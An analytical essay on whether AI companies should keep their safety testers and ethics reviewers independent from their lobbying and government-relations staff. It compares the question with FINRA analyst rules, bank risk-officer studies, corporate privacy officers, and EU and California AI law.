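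FINRA requires a committee that reports to the board to approve each lead analyst's pay at least once a year. Investment bankers may not sit on the committee. It considers the quality of the analyst's work and how well the recommended shares performed, and it must record its reasons. FINRA also bars employees from retaliating against an analyst for an unfavourable report, and bars analysts from helping to win banking business.

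Other parts of the rule deal with problems that have come up in AI review:

- Firms must publish the percentage of shares they rate buy, hold and sell, and how many companies in each group were recent banking clients. Microsoft publishes no comparable count of refusals in its section on sensitive uses.
- A firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers, and either publish a final report or give its reason for stopping. An AI company can drop a line of testing without telling anyone.
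- Colleagues outside banking may check the facts in parts of a draft, but those parts can't include the rating. If the analyst then wants to change the rating, legal or compliance staff must approve a written justification, and the firm must keep the drafts for three years.

The terms on fact-checking would help address the kind of editing Nicholas Carlini described at Google. Lawyers could still correct a legal term, since FINRA exempts legal and compliance staff from the ban on reading drafts. But to count as compliance reviewers under the rule, they must not have authority to dictate a rating. The saved drafts would also let an investigator tell a correction from a softened finding.

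FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million over its supervision and its disclosure of research conflicts, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*. Smaller firms are exempt from most of the structural requirements if they average ten or fewer banking deals a year and make no more than $5 million from them, but they must still protect analysts from pressure. An AI start-up with one reviewer would probably need a similar exemption.

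The original settlement has ended. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) explains that the agency agreed in December 2025 to drop the remaining terms because FINRA's rule had replaced them. The court approved the change. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, had called for this in July, and its *Form Meets Function* (2025) also argued for looser disclosure requirements in FINRA's rule. The firms thus kept lobbying over the separation for more than 20 years, and anyone designing a similar separation for AI should expect the same.

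Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, objected to ending the settlement, and especially to losing a requirement that a chaperone attend every communication between analysts and bankers. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, answered that the rule covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement and that firms can still use chaperones where they make sense. Levitt had pointed to a firm outside the settlement whose analyst improperly sought banking business in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several firms inside the settlement had done the same thing over the same share sale.

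Cook's point about the chaperones is reasonable, although he was defending his own organisation's rules. The episode is also fairly discouraging for firewalls in general. Both groups of firms had to follow rules against this behaviour, and analysts in both groups broke them. The rules let FINRA punish the firms afterwards, which an outsider can't do when an AI company breaks a promise it made only to itself.

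Of the four sets of rules, FINRA's deals most directly with pay, budgets and drafts, which makes it the most appealing to copy. It would clearly bar a head of lobbying from controlling the reviewers' budget. Keeping lobbyists away from reviewers would still leave a larger conflict of interest, because AI reviewers rate their own employer's products, whereas analysts rate other companies.

Advocates are also harder to identify than investment bankers. Hassabis promoted a new regulator while running DeepMind, and Brad Smith and Dario Amodei have argued publicly for AI policies. If an AI company barred every executive who lobbies from setting the review budget, it might have almost no senior executives left to set it. A board committee could set it instead, if its members had the time and knew enough about testing.

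A committee that sets a stock analyst's pay can use share prices as some evidence of whether the analyst was right. Committees paying AI reviewers would often lack such evidence, since the worst risks rarely produce clear feedback. They would have to judge the quality of the reviewers' tests instead, or have outsiders repeat some of them.

### What the four fields have in common

All four fields restrict the checker's other duties, but some restrict them much more than others. The table gives a strict and a looser version of each main safeguard.

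| Safeguard | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible duties | US health inspector general: no legal or financial work | GDPR: other work allowed unless it creates a conflict |
| Control of pay | FINRA: approval by a committee that reports to the board and includes no bankers | Basel Committee: pay may depend on the whole bank's results, but not on those of the business line checked |
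| Access to the board | Basel Committee: direct access, bypassing managers when necessary | GDPR: reports to the highest level of management, which may not be the board |
| Protection from dismissal | German law: dismissal of the data protection officer only for just cause | Basel Committee: board and supervisor learn why the head of compliance left |

These safeguards depend on each other. A reviewer with direct access to the board may not use it if a lobbyist sets their bonus, and a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss may still have no budget for tests. Microsoft's regular briefings to a board committee are useful but cover only part of one row.

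Regulators in these fields can also require companies to keep the reviewer's job, which is usually not true of voluntary ethics review. An EU company that must have a data protection officer can't abolish the post because the officer causes it trouble. Microsoft could lay off its Ethics and Society team, and OpenAI could break up its AGI Readiness team, without anyone's permission. Strong protection for individual reviewers would do little if the company could close their whole department.

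These fields also don't treat contact with officials as a problem in itself. Under the GDPR, the data protection officer cooperates with the regulator and acts as its contact point. The Basel Committee expects that compliance staff may deal with regulators and standard-setting bodies. FINRA forbids activities closer to selling, such as an analyst joining a pitch to a potential banking client.

An AI company could draw a similar line. A reviewer could explain to a regulator how a weapons test worked and what its results were, but would not help the lobbyists persuade legislators to reject a testing law. Some meetings will be hard to classify. If a senator asks the reviewer whether the law is necessary, even an honest answer could be advocacy, but refusing to answer could leave the senator without the best-informed opinion at the meeting.

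## Do independent reporting lines improve results?

Studies of banks have tested whether a reviewer's place in the hierarchy matters. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, who monitors risk across the whole company. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit these banks at about the same time, and those whose risk officers had more power or reported directly to the board did better. But after a 2010 US law made more banks appoint risk officers and committees, those banks did not become measurably safer. The pressure on reviewers in these studies also comes mostly from traders and executives seeking profits, not from lobbyists.

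### An index of the risk officer's power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. The researchers read each company's filings back to 1994 and recorded six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
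- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- their pay as a share of the chief executive's, leaving out the risk officer's shares and options
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six items into one score with principal component analysis, a method that gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide which items mattered most, but the weights don't reflect which ones prevent losses. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, while Bank of America had 0.79 and Citigroup 0.48.

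The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. During the crisis, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between Citigroup and Bank of America, lost about 0.8 percentage points less on those days. Its bad loans were lower by about half a percent of its assets, and its shares returned about 9 percentage points more per year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for.

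Without those adjustments, the correlation between the score and tail risk was close to zero, partly because the biggest companies had both high scores and high risk. The researchers also expected companies with strong risk officers to have bought fewer risky mortgage securities, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for size. So it is unclear what the risk officers did differently.

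The main index also leaves out the reporting line. An alternative version that adds whether management's risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive gave similar results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting line. The index also doesn't measure compliance officers separately, because Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief compliance officer with a company-wide role as a risk officer.

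When the researchers examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the board's oversight. This suggests that experienced directors who meet often may matter more than the reviewer's own rank. But over the longer period, neither measure clearly predicted tail risk once the researchers compared each company with itself over time.

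Keys and colleagues studied something closer to a product review. They found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the total pay of top executives, according to Ellul and Yerramilli.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested the reporting line directly. They recorded how 85 fairly large US banks were organised in 2006, then measured their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 26%. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered a bank's return, after adjusting for factors such as size and capital.

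| Feature in 2006 | Banks | Difference in return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reported to the board | 7 | +24 |
| Risk officer reported to the chief executive | 6 | −28 |
| Risk officer sat on the executive board | 31 | −4, not significant |
| Board had a separate risk committee | about 20 | −31 |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | – | +5 |

The first two rows imply a gap of 52 points between reporting to the board and reporting to the chief executive. It is very hard to believe that a reporting line made that much difference when the average bank lost 26%. With so few banks in each group, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the gap. By the usual statistical standard, the benefit of reporting to the board could be from about 7 to 41 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive from almost nothing to 55. The direction of the effect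 seems more trustworthy than its size, especially as the same pattern appeared in the banks' profits.

All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive also sat on the executive board, so a seat there evidently doesn't let a reviewer bypass the chief executive. Banks with a risk committee did better than banks that had none, but only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times. An AI company may therefore change little by creating an impressive title or a new committee.

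### Cautious banks may choose independent reviewers

A bank that dislikes risk will probably make safer loans and give its risk officer more independence. It would then do well in a crisis even if the officer had no effect.

Suppose ten cautious banks each lose 10% in a crisis and ten bold ones each lose 30%. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones have independent risk officers, who have no effect on losses. The banks with independent officers lose 14% on average, and the others lose 26%. A researcher who couldn't see which banks were cautious would credit the officers with reducing losses by 12 percentage points.

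Ellul and Yerramilli studied how banks responded to the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. These high-risk banks seem to have kept both their appetite for risk and their weak controls.

The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution between banks. The link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk remained. But this comparison doesn't account for changes in a bank's caution. For example, a new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year.

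Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to predict each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. Other banks' decisions shouldn't directly affect a bank's losses years later, so any link would more likely come from its own risk management. The results were in the same direction, although those for tail risk were only borderline significant. Banks of similar size may also have shared other traits, such as how they responded to a major 1999 banking law. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' caution could not explain the whole pattern, but accepted that the effect of those changes was very hard to separate from that of risk management.

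Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused those reporting lines. They stated that they had no valid way to remove hidden differences between banks, but they did adjust for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, which should capture some of its lasting caution. With this adjustment, the estimates barely changed among the 75 banks old enough to include. This is reassuring, but performance in one earlier crisis is a rough measure of how cautious a bank is.

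### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly avoided this problem by taking the choice away from banks. It required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. It subtracted the change in risk in one group from the change in the other, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. Bank risk fell after the law passed, so simply comparing the years before and after would have made the new committees look responsible for the decline.

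The researchers also compared banks with assets just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. They couldn't do the same for risk officers because too few banks had assets near $50 billion.

By 2023, the researchers had run 120 versions of the analysis, using data up to 2018 and several measures of risk. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, having the required committee or officer clearly reduced risk in 3% of the versions, clearly increased it in 14%, and made no clear difference in the rest. Chance alone would produce about as many reductions.

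This is the strongest design of the three, but it doesn't test independence well. The law required risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public filings whether the officers did. A bank could have met the requirement with an officer whom nobody listened to. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned about risky loans before the crisis but couldn't restrain the senior managers he warned.

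The effect may also depend on whether a bank wanted its risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to create one. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk by some measures, particularly if its members knew a lot about the subject. They had fewer extreme losses, but their share prices moved more from day to day.

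That difference could mean that committees work only where the board wants them, or that the banks that chose them were already cautious. The researchers also interviewed the heads of 14 risk committees, who said they actively questioned managers but had less time to do so because of tasks required by regulators. Committee heads are unlikely to say that their own committees simply approve what managers propose, so their complaint about time is more believable than their claim to question managers.

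Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarised two studies that found even less benefit. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin concluded that hiring a risk officer led banks to take more risk with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. They suggested that having the officer made people at the banks feel entitled to take more chances. Hines and Peters found that the risk committees that financial firms set up voluntarily before the crisis were largely symbolic.

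A bank that understands its risks better can reasonably take more of them, so more risk isn't always a sign of failure. Likewise, an AI company with excellent testers might release a more powerful model than it otherwise would. A study that measured only how dangerous the company's models were would miss the testers' contribution.

### Applying this to AI companies

The banking results are some evidence that a head of AI review should report to the board, as the Basel Committee recommends for compliance staff when necessary. They are much weaker evidence that moving reviewers out of a lobbying division would help. Aebi and colleagues compared reporting to the board with reporting to the chief executive, and none of these researchers compared reporting to a head of government relations with reporting to a head of engineering. Google's testers moved from one executive's division to another's,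 so the studies provide little evidence on whether that made their work better or worse.

There are also too few AI companies for a similar study. Suppose three of the six companies described earlier had independent reviewers, and those three had the three best safety records. This is the clearest result possible with six companies. But there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so it would happen by chance one time in 20 even if independence made no difference. The study also could not adjust for the companies' size, products or caution.

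Banks have daily share prices and a standard way to count bad loans, but AI companies have no agreed measure of harm. The number of reported incidents depends on how many people use a product and how hard anyone looks for problems, so a company with good reviewers could easily appear more dangerous because it finds and publishes more of them. Share price would be a poor substitute, since a harmful chatbot may be very profitable for years.

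Reporting lines were hard to find even in banking. When Aebi and colleagues checked 25 more randomly chosen banks, none had published all the information the researchers needed. AI companies usually disclose less about who manages their reviewers, as the "unknown" entries for Meta, OpenAI and IBM showed.

It would be more practical to compare individual reviews than whole companies. Microsoft alone carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI in a year. For each review, researchers would need to know:

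- who set the reviewer's pay and who approved the report at the time
- the risk rating in the first draft and in the final version
- whether the company released the product, and on what conditions
- how the product did in a later test by outsiders who didn't know the reviewer's reporting line

A reorganisation like Google's could then serve the same purpose in a study as the Dodd-Frank Act. Researchers would measure how often the transferred team missed a serious problem before and after September 2026, then subtract the change at a similar team that stayed where it was. The comparison team would need to test the same models, because Gemini's leadership and schedule were changing at about the same time.

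Such a study would need many reviews. In the earlier invented example, pressure on reviewers raised the share of cleared models that were unsafe from 1.2% to 4.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, outsiders would have to retest about 480 cleared products from before the change and 480 from after it. Adding a comparison team would roughly double both numbers. Microsoft might have enough products for this, but a lab that releases a few large models a year would not. Its researchers could instead compare draft and final ratings for individual tests, though a changed rating is weaker evidence than a missed danger.

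A company could get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning some reviews to staff whose pay is set by a board committee. But companies willing to try this would probably be more cautious than most, so the result might not hold for others.

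## What is gained by keeping review and policy work together?

Nobody has measured what AI companies lose when they combine review with lobbying, so the choice depends partly on what they gain. The best argument for combining the two is that a reviewer who deals with governments may have more influence inside the company. Most of the evidence for this is about chief privacy officers, who do a different job.

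### The influence of privacy officers

A 1994 study of seven American companies found that top executives hardly considered privacy in important decisions and left it to mid-level managers, who often didn't know the right answer. By 2012 many large companies had a chief privacy officer in senior management, though Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Two researchers at Berkeley, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, wanted to know why.

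Bamberger and Mulligan started by interviewing the privacy chiefs of nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, their account of that first study, explains that others in the field had identified these officers as leaders. The project grew to more than 60 interviews in North America and Europe, most of them face to face and at least an hour and a half long. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) also drew on organisation charts, internal documents and talks with engineers.

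The American officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including government officials, privacy campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. This helped them inside the company because the law was vague and customers' expectations kept changing. Executives couldn't easily work out what they had to do, so they deferred to the privacy officers, who could. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means".

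Bamberger and Mulligan had done over 100 interviews in five countries by the time they published a book on the subject in 2015. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that having "one foot outside the corporation" makes a privacy officer more independent as well as more important. Their main example was Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that led to the imprisonment of a journalist, Shi Tao. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customers' data. The law had not changed in between, but the company had given its privacy staff more power and money. It had also been through a humiliating hearing in Congress, which may have mattered just as much.

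An AI reviewer could plausibly gain influence in the same way. A test result alone may not persuade an executive who wants to launch soon, but the executive will probably listen more carefully if the reviewer has just heard a regulator in a meeting describe that exact problem as grounds for an investigation.

The study is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with good reputations and did not expect the answers to apply to companies in general. An officer who met officials every week but had no influence would probably not have made the list. Companies may also send officers to meet officials because those officers are already powerful. The researchers did not set out to measure how well any company protected privacy, so an influential officer might still have worked for a company that protected it badly.

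Contact with governments doesn't guarantee privacy officers influence within their companies. In Spain, privacy officers spent most of their time on compliance and government relations and had much less contact with the business units. Privacy also played a much smaller part in company decisions there than at the leading American and German firms.

The purpose of the contact matters too. The American officers met outsiders largely to find out what they expected, then turned those expectations into company rules, whereas a lobbyist meets many of the same people to change their minds. A company could let its reviewers talk to regulators and campaigners without making the reviewers report to its head of lobbying.

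Bamberger and Mulligan also traced the officers' power partly to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had begun to punish companies for unfair or deceptive privacy practices. Most states had also passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. Lobbying that weakens such a regulator also reduces the power of the company's own reviewers.

### Why ethics teams get ignored

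Another argument for combining review and policy work is that an ethics team on its own is easy to ignore. The 17 people interviewed for *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), in addition to its fieldwork, all worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and many struggled to say where in the company their jobs belonged. Some companies weren't sure whether an ethics lead should report to someone focused on internal work, such as the chief technical officer, or to someone who dealt more with the outside world, such as the top lawyer.

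One research leader said that when employees see an ethics process as a pointless obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Another person said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A head of global affairs would understand that argument immediately, while a head of engineering might not understand it until after a scandal.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their organisations usually acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some staff had learned to use this, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

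Policy staff could make that threat sound more credible, because they know which senators would read the article. The researchers also presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve a fictional AI company. One recommendation was to coordinate pressure from inside and outside the company, which fits the case for keeping review and policy work together.

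The first recommendation on the list, however, was to let people at different levels veto a project. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) also suggests that ethics workers need formal authority. The workers in that study had to rely on charm and personal influence because the company's formal structure gave them little support. This often put them at high personal risk, which could be worse for people from marginalised groups.

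All three studies are good evidence that ethics staff without formal power struggle, but none tested whether reporting to a lobbyist would help. Rakova and colleagues recruited people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams, and four of the 26 had policy jobs. Working near policy staff evidently didn't solve the problem for everyone. Giving ethics staff the right to stop a launch, or at least to make an executive justify it in writing, would address their lack of power more directly.

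A team that helps the lobbyists may at least be harder to close. In 2023, Microsoft kept its policy-minded Office of Responsible AI and laid off its Ethics and Society team. But at industry events, Metcalf and colleagues often heard ethics described as a way to stave off government regulation. An executive who funds reviews for that reason has less reason to keep funding them once a proposed regulation has been defeated.

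### What reviewers and advocates can learn from each other

Suppose a legislature wants companies to repeat a three-week hacking test after every update to a model. A reviewer would know that the company makes small updates every few days, most of which have nothing to do with hacking, and could suggest which changes ought to trigger a new test. The company's advocate might only say that the rule is too expensive. The reviewer's answer is more useful to the legislature and would probably lead to a better law.

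Reviewers can also stop advocates from making false claims. If an advocate plans to tell a committee that the company tests every model for weapons risks, a reviewer on the same team may remember one that was released without full testing.

Advocates, in turn, often know months ahead what a new law will require, as Microsoft's staff did with the EU's bans. If they tell reviewers early, the reviewers can change a test before developers finish the product. Advocates also hear complaints from officials and campaigners that never reach engineers.

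These are real benefits, but most of them require the two teams to talk to each other, which they can do without sharing a boss. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed learned a great deal from officers at other companies, partly through a professional association that had more than 12,000 members by 2013. One of them thought companies shared so freely because good privacy protection was worth more to the whole industry than to any single firm. If people at different companies can exchange this much, two departments of the same company should be able to do the same.

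Supporters of a shared team could fairly reply that formal requests miss things. An advocate has to know what to ask, and people in another division are often slow to answer. An advocate who overhears a discussion of a failed test may spot a problem with next week's testimony that no formal request would have revealed. But that advocate can also comment on the test before the reviewer has written it up.

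Knowing the law too well also carries a risk. Spanish and French firms generally described a more box-ticking approach to privacy than the leading American and German ones. An advocate who can say exactly what a new law will require might make reviews more efficient, or might encourage reviewers to test only for those requirements. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, since no rules yet cover many of its harms.

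### Independence from developers, and access to them

A corporate division such as Google's may also protect reviewers from pressure to launch, though Google didn't give that as its reason for moving its testers.

Bamberger and Mulligan's own research gives a reason not to rely on this argument. In interviews about US federal agencies, privacy officers told them that high-level policy work could interfere with daily reviews because it made colleagues see privacy as political. The reviews depended on trust and on being present when a project began. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one said. Mulligan and Bamberger concluded in *The Modern Privacy Function* that the daily work needs "trusted insider status, not independence", along with full and early access to the people doing the project.

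For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists and based the article on those who had worked for high-tech companies. Many thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data, or simply encrypting it. Few engineers remembered meeting one-to-one with a privacy specialist about their work. Privacy departments set up as independent units tended to leave the engineers alone, so engineers with no privacy training made decisions as they went.

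Waldman didn't claim that these engineers were typical, and many of them may have worked at companies with weaker privacy officers than the ones Bamberger and Mulligan chose. The two studies are therefore compatible. A privacy officer can influence the chief executive even if the engineers have never heard of the officer's policy.

Some of the leading companies dealt with this by splitting the work. One had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who put it into practice inside the business units. The specialists in the units reported to the privacy chief at some companies and to somebody else at others. An AI company could similarly keep its testers beside the developers and have a small central team talk to governments, whereas Google moved the testing team itself.

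An invented example shows how access can matter more than independence. Suppose a lab's new models have 100 serious problems. Testers inside the lab know enough to find 95 of them, but drop a fifth of these findings under pressure from the lab's managers, leaving 76 in the final reports. Testers in a corporate division hear about new features later and find only 75 problems. They face less pressure and drop only one finding in 20, but that still leaves only about 71 in the final reports.

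If they could find more than 80 of the problems, they would do better. The true figures could easily favour either arrangement, and would also depend on whether global affairs put its own pressure on the findings. But a company that moves its testers to protect their independence should probably first check how much they will still be able to see.

### US government access before release

A US presidential order in June 2026 gave AI companies a new reason to coordinate review and policy work by asking them to share powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) described the arrangement as voluntary and said officials had no authority to approve or block a launch. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess,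 2026) still listed basic open questions, including which models would count and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

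The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework by 3 August but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is meant to test how well advanced models can hack.

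Test results are now part of a company's relations with the government. Suppose a company's own testers find that a new model can break into two of ten practice networks, and government testers then get it to break into six. The officials may have had better tools, or the company's testers may not have tried hard enough. A lobbyist can't explain the difference alone, and a bad explanation could delay the company by weeks. The company also has to fit the government's tests into its launch schedule. It would handle both tasks badly if it kept its testers and its government relations staff completely apart.

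Secrecy strengthens the case for coordination. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. If government relations staff are the ones who have seen the rules, a reviewer needs their help to find out what the government will test.

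The same reasons also make a shared team more worrying. A bad test result that once could only embarrass a lobbyist or lose them an argument might now delay the product. An executive who manages both the testers and the talks with officials may also decide which results the officials see, and outsiders can't easily check this while the rules are secret. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting AI output in high-stakes settings on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It seems reasonable to hold companies' reports about their models to the same standard.

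A company can get most of the benefit without giving the lobbyists control if its testers deal directly with the government's testers and the policy staff handle only dates and legal terms. The policy staff would still need to know about serious findings, but they wouldn't need the power to change them.

Government tests also give companies a reason to be honest, since it is risky to play down a danger that officials may find within a month. But this applies mainly to hacking and does little for research like the Google team's chatbot studies, which a framework for testing hacking wouldn't cover. An executive in charge of government relations might reasonably put more staff on the tests that officials will check, and the chatbot studies could lose people without anyone objecting to a finding.

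## Which safeguards are available, and what does AI law require?

An executive who manages both testing and government relations could probably cut back research like Google's chatbot studies without breaking the main AI laws of the EU, California or New York. None of those laws prohibits a company from putting its AI reviewers under someone who lobbies. The EU's rules are mostly meant to separate reviewers from the people who build products, while the two states mainly require companies to publish their procedures and follow them. A company that wants to protect reviewers from its lobbyists must therefore add its own safeguards, though in California it can make some of them legally binding.

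### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. Its Article 41 requires very large platforms and search engines, such as YouTube, Facebook and Bing, to have a compliance function "independent from their operational functions" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Compliance staff must have enough authority and resources to monitor whether the company follows the Act, and must have access to the company's management body. The company can't remove the head of compliance without that body's approval.

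Article 41 also makes the management body responsible for preventing conflicts of interest. A regulator could argue that lobbying creates such a conflict, but the article doesn't mention lobbying, and a global affairs division probably isn't an "operational function" in the ordinary sense. The article protects only staff who check compliance with the DSA, so it doesn't cover a team that tests AI models for weapons risks. The article would probably affect Gemini only where Google builds the model into a service such as Search.

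Platforms must hire an independent auditor every year. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* compared all the first-year audits and found some of the most positive results for Article 41(6), which requires the management body to regularly approve and review the company's strategies for handling risk. However, directors can do this on schedule even while their compliance staff are under heavy pressure.

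The results for individual companies add little. Auditors made five adverse findings about Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to Meta (2024). These concerned Meta's library of advertisements, recommendations on Facebook Dating and gaps in a transparency report, so none was about the compliance function. Google had 21 negative findings in its 2025 audits. Google (2025) objected to the pass-or-fail grading because a negative finding may concern only documentation or a problem the company has already fixed. The objection is fair, and the total doesn't show how independent Google's compliance staff are. Microsoft's services were also in the first round, but Deloitte's overall result can't show how Microsoft did.

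In the second year of DSA audits, auditors again found most fault with terms and conditions, notices to users and transparency reports, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. For example, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on whether platforms told users promptly about decisions and how to challenge them. Independence is much harder to measure than late notices, which an auditor can count. Platforms also defined some compliance benchmarks themselves, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) noted, so a good result may mean only that a company met its own definition.

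### The EU code of practice for AI models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the European Commission calls a "voluntary tool". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There has been little time for a test case.

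The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers "systemic risks", which are roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It splits the responsibility for them into four parts:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
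- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, including by carrying out risk assessments.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

A large company that adopts this structure is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but it may choose a different structure. The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development. The code does not similarly bar that executive from being responsible for lobbying.

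By this standard, Google's transfer looks like an improvement. The standard would bar Koray Kavukcuoglu from being the monitoring executive because he runs Gemini's development, but it would allow a head of global affairs to take the role. The Basel Committee's rules for banks have the same gap.

Other parts of the code may help the testers more. A company must give the people responsible for these risks appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". Google might struggle to claim that it had done this if Gemini's developers stopped telling the testers about planned features. The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including incentives and "sufficient independence of staff" that encourage an unbiased assessment. A bonus for defeating a testing law would fit badly with that, but because this is only an example, it would be a weak basis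 for a penalty on its own.

The code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explain later changes to it and keep track of key decisions about risk. They must keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least ten years after release. Officials could compare these records with what the company's lobbyists were telling them at the time. But the code doesn't expressly require companies to keep first drafts.

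### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure they follow it. A company could describe a reporting line that runs through its head of lobbying and still satisfy the law.

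But the company must then follow its framework. If Google wrote in its framework that nobody with lobbying duties may change the rating of a weapons test, each violation could cost it up to $1 million. Google could drop the rule later, but would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The fine is small for Google, and only the state's attorney general can sue, but this would still let someone outside the company enforce a firewall.

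SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban could cover what a lobbyist tells a legislator, because it isn't limited to safety reports. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a lobbyist who had read a contrary test result would find it hard to claim that exemption. A careful company would therefore keep its lobbyists well informed, though a less careful one might prefer that they not ask about test results.

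The law's whistleblower protections let some reviewers raise concerns without going through their own manager. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

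Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, the company must share the reports with its officers and directors, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it. This gives employees a narrow right to escalate concerns. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but welcomes its secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

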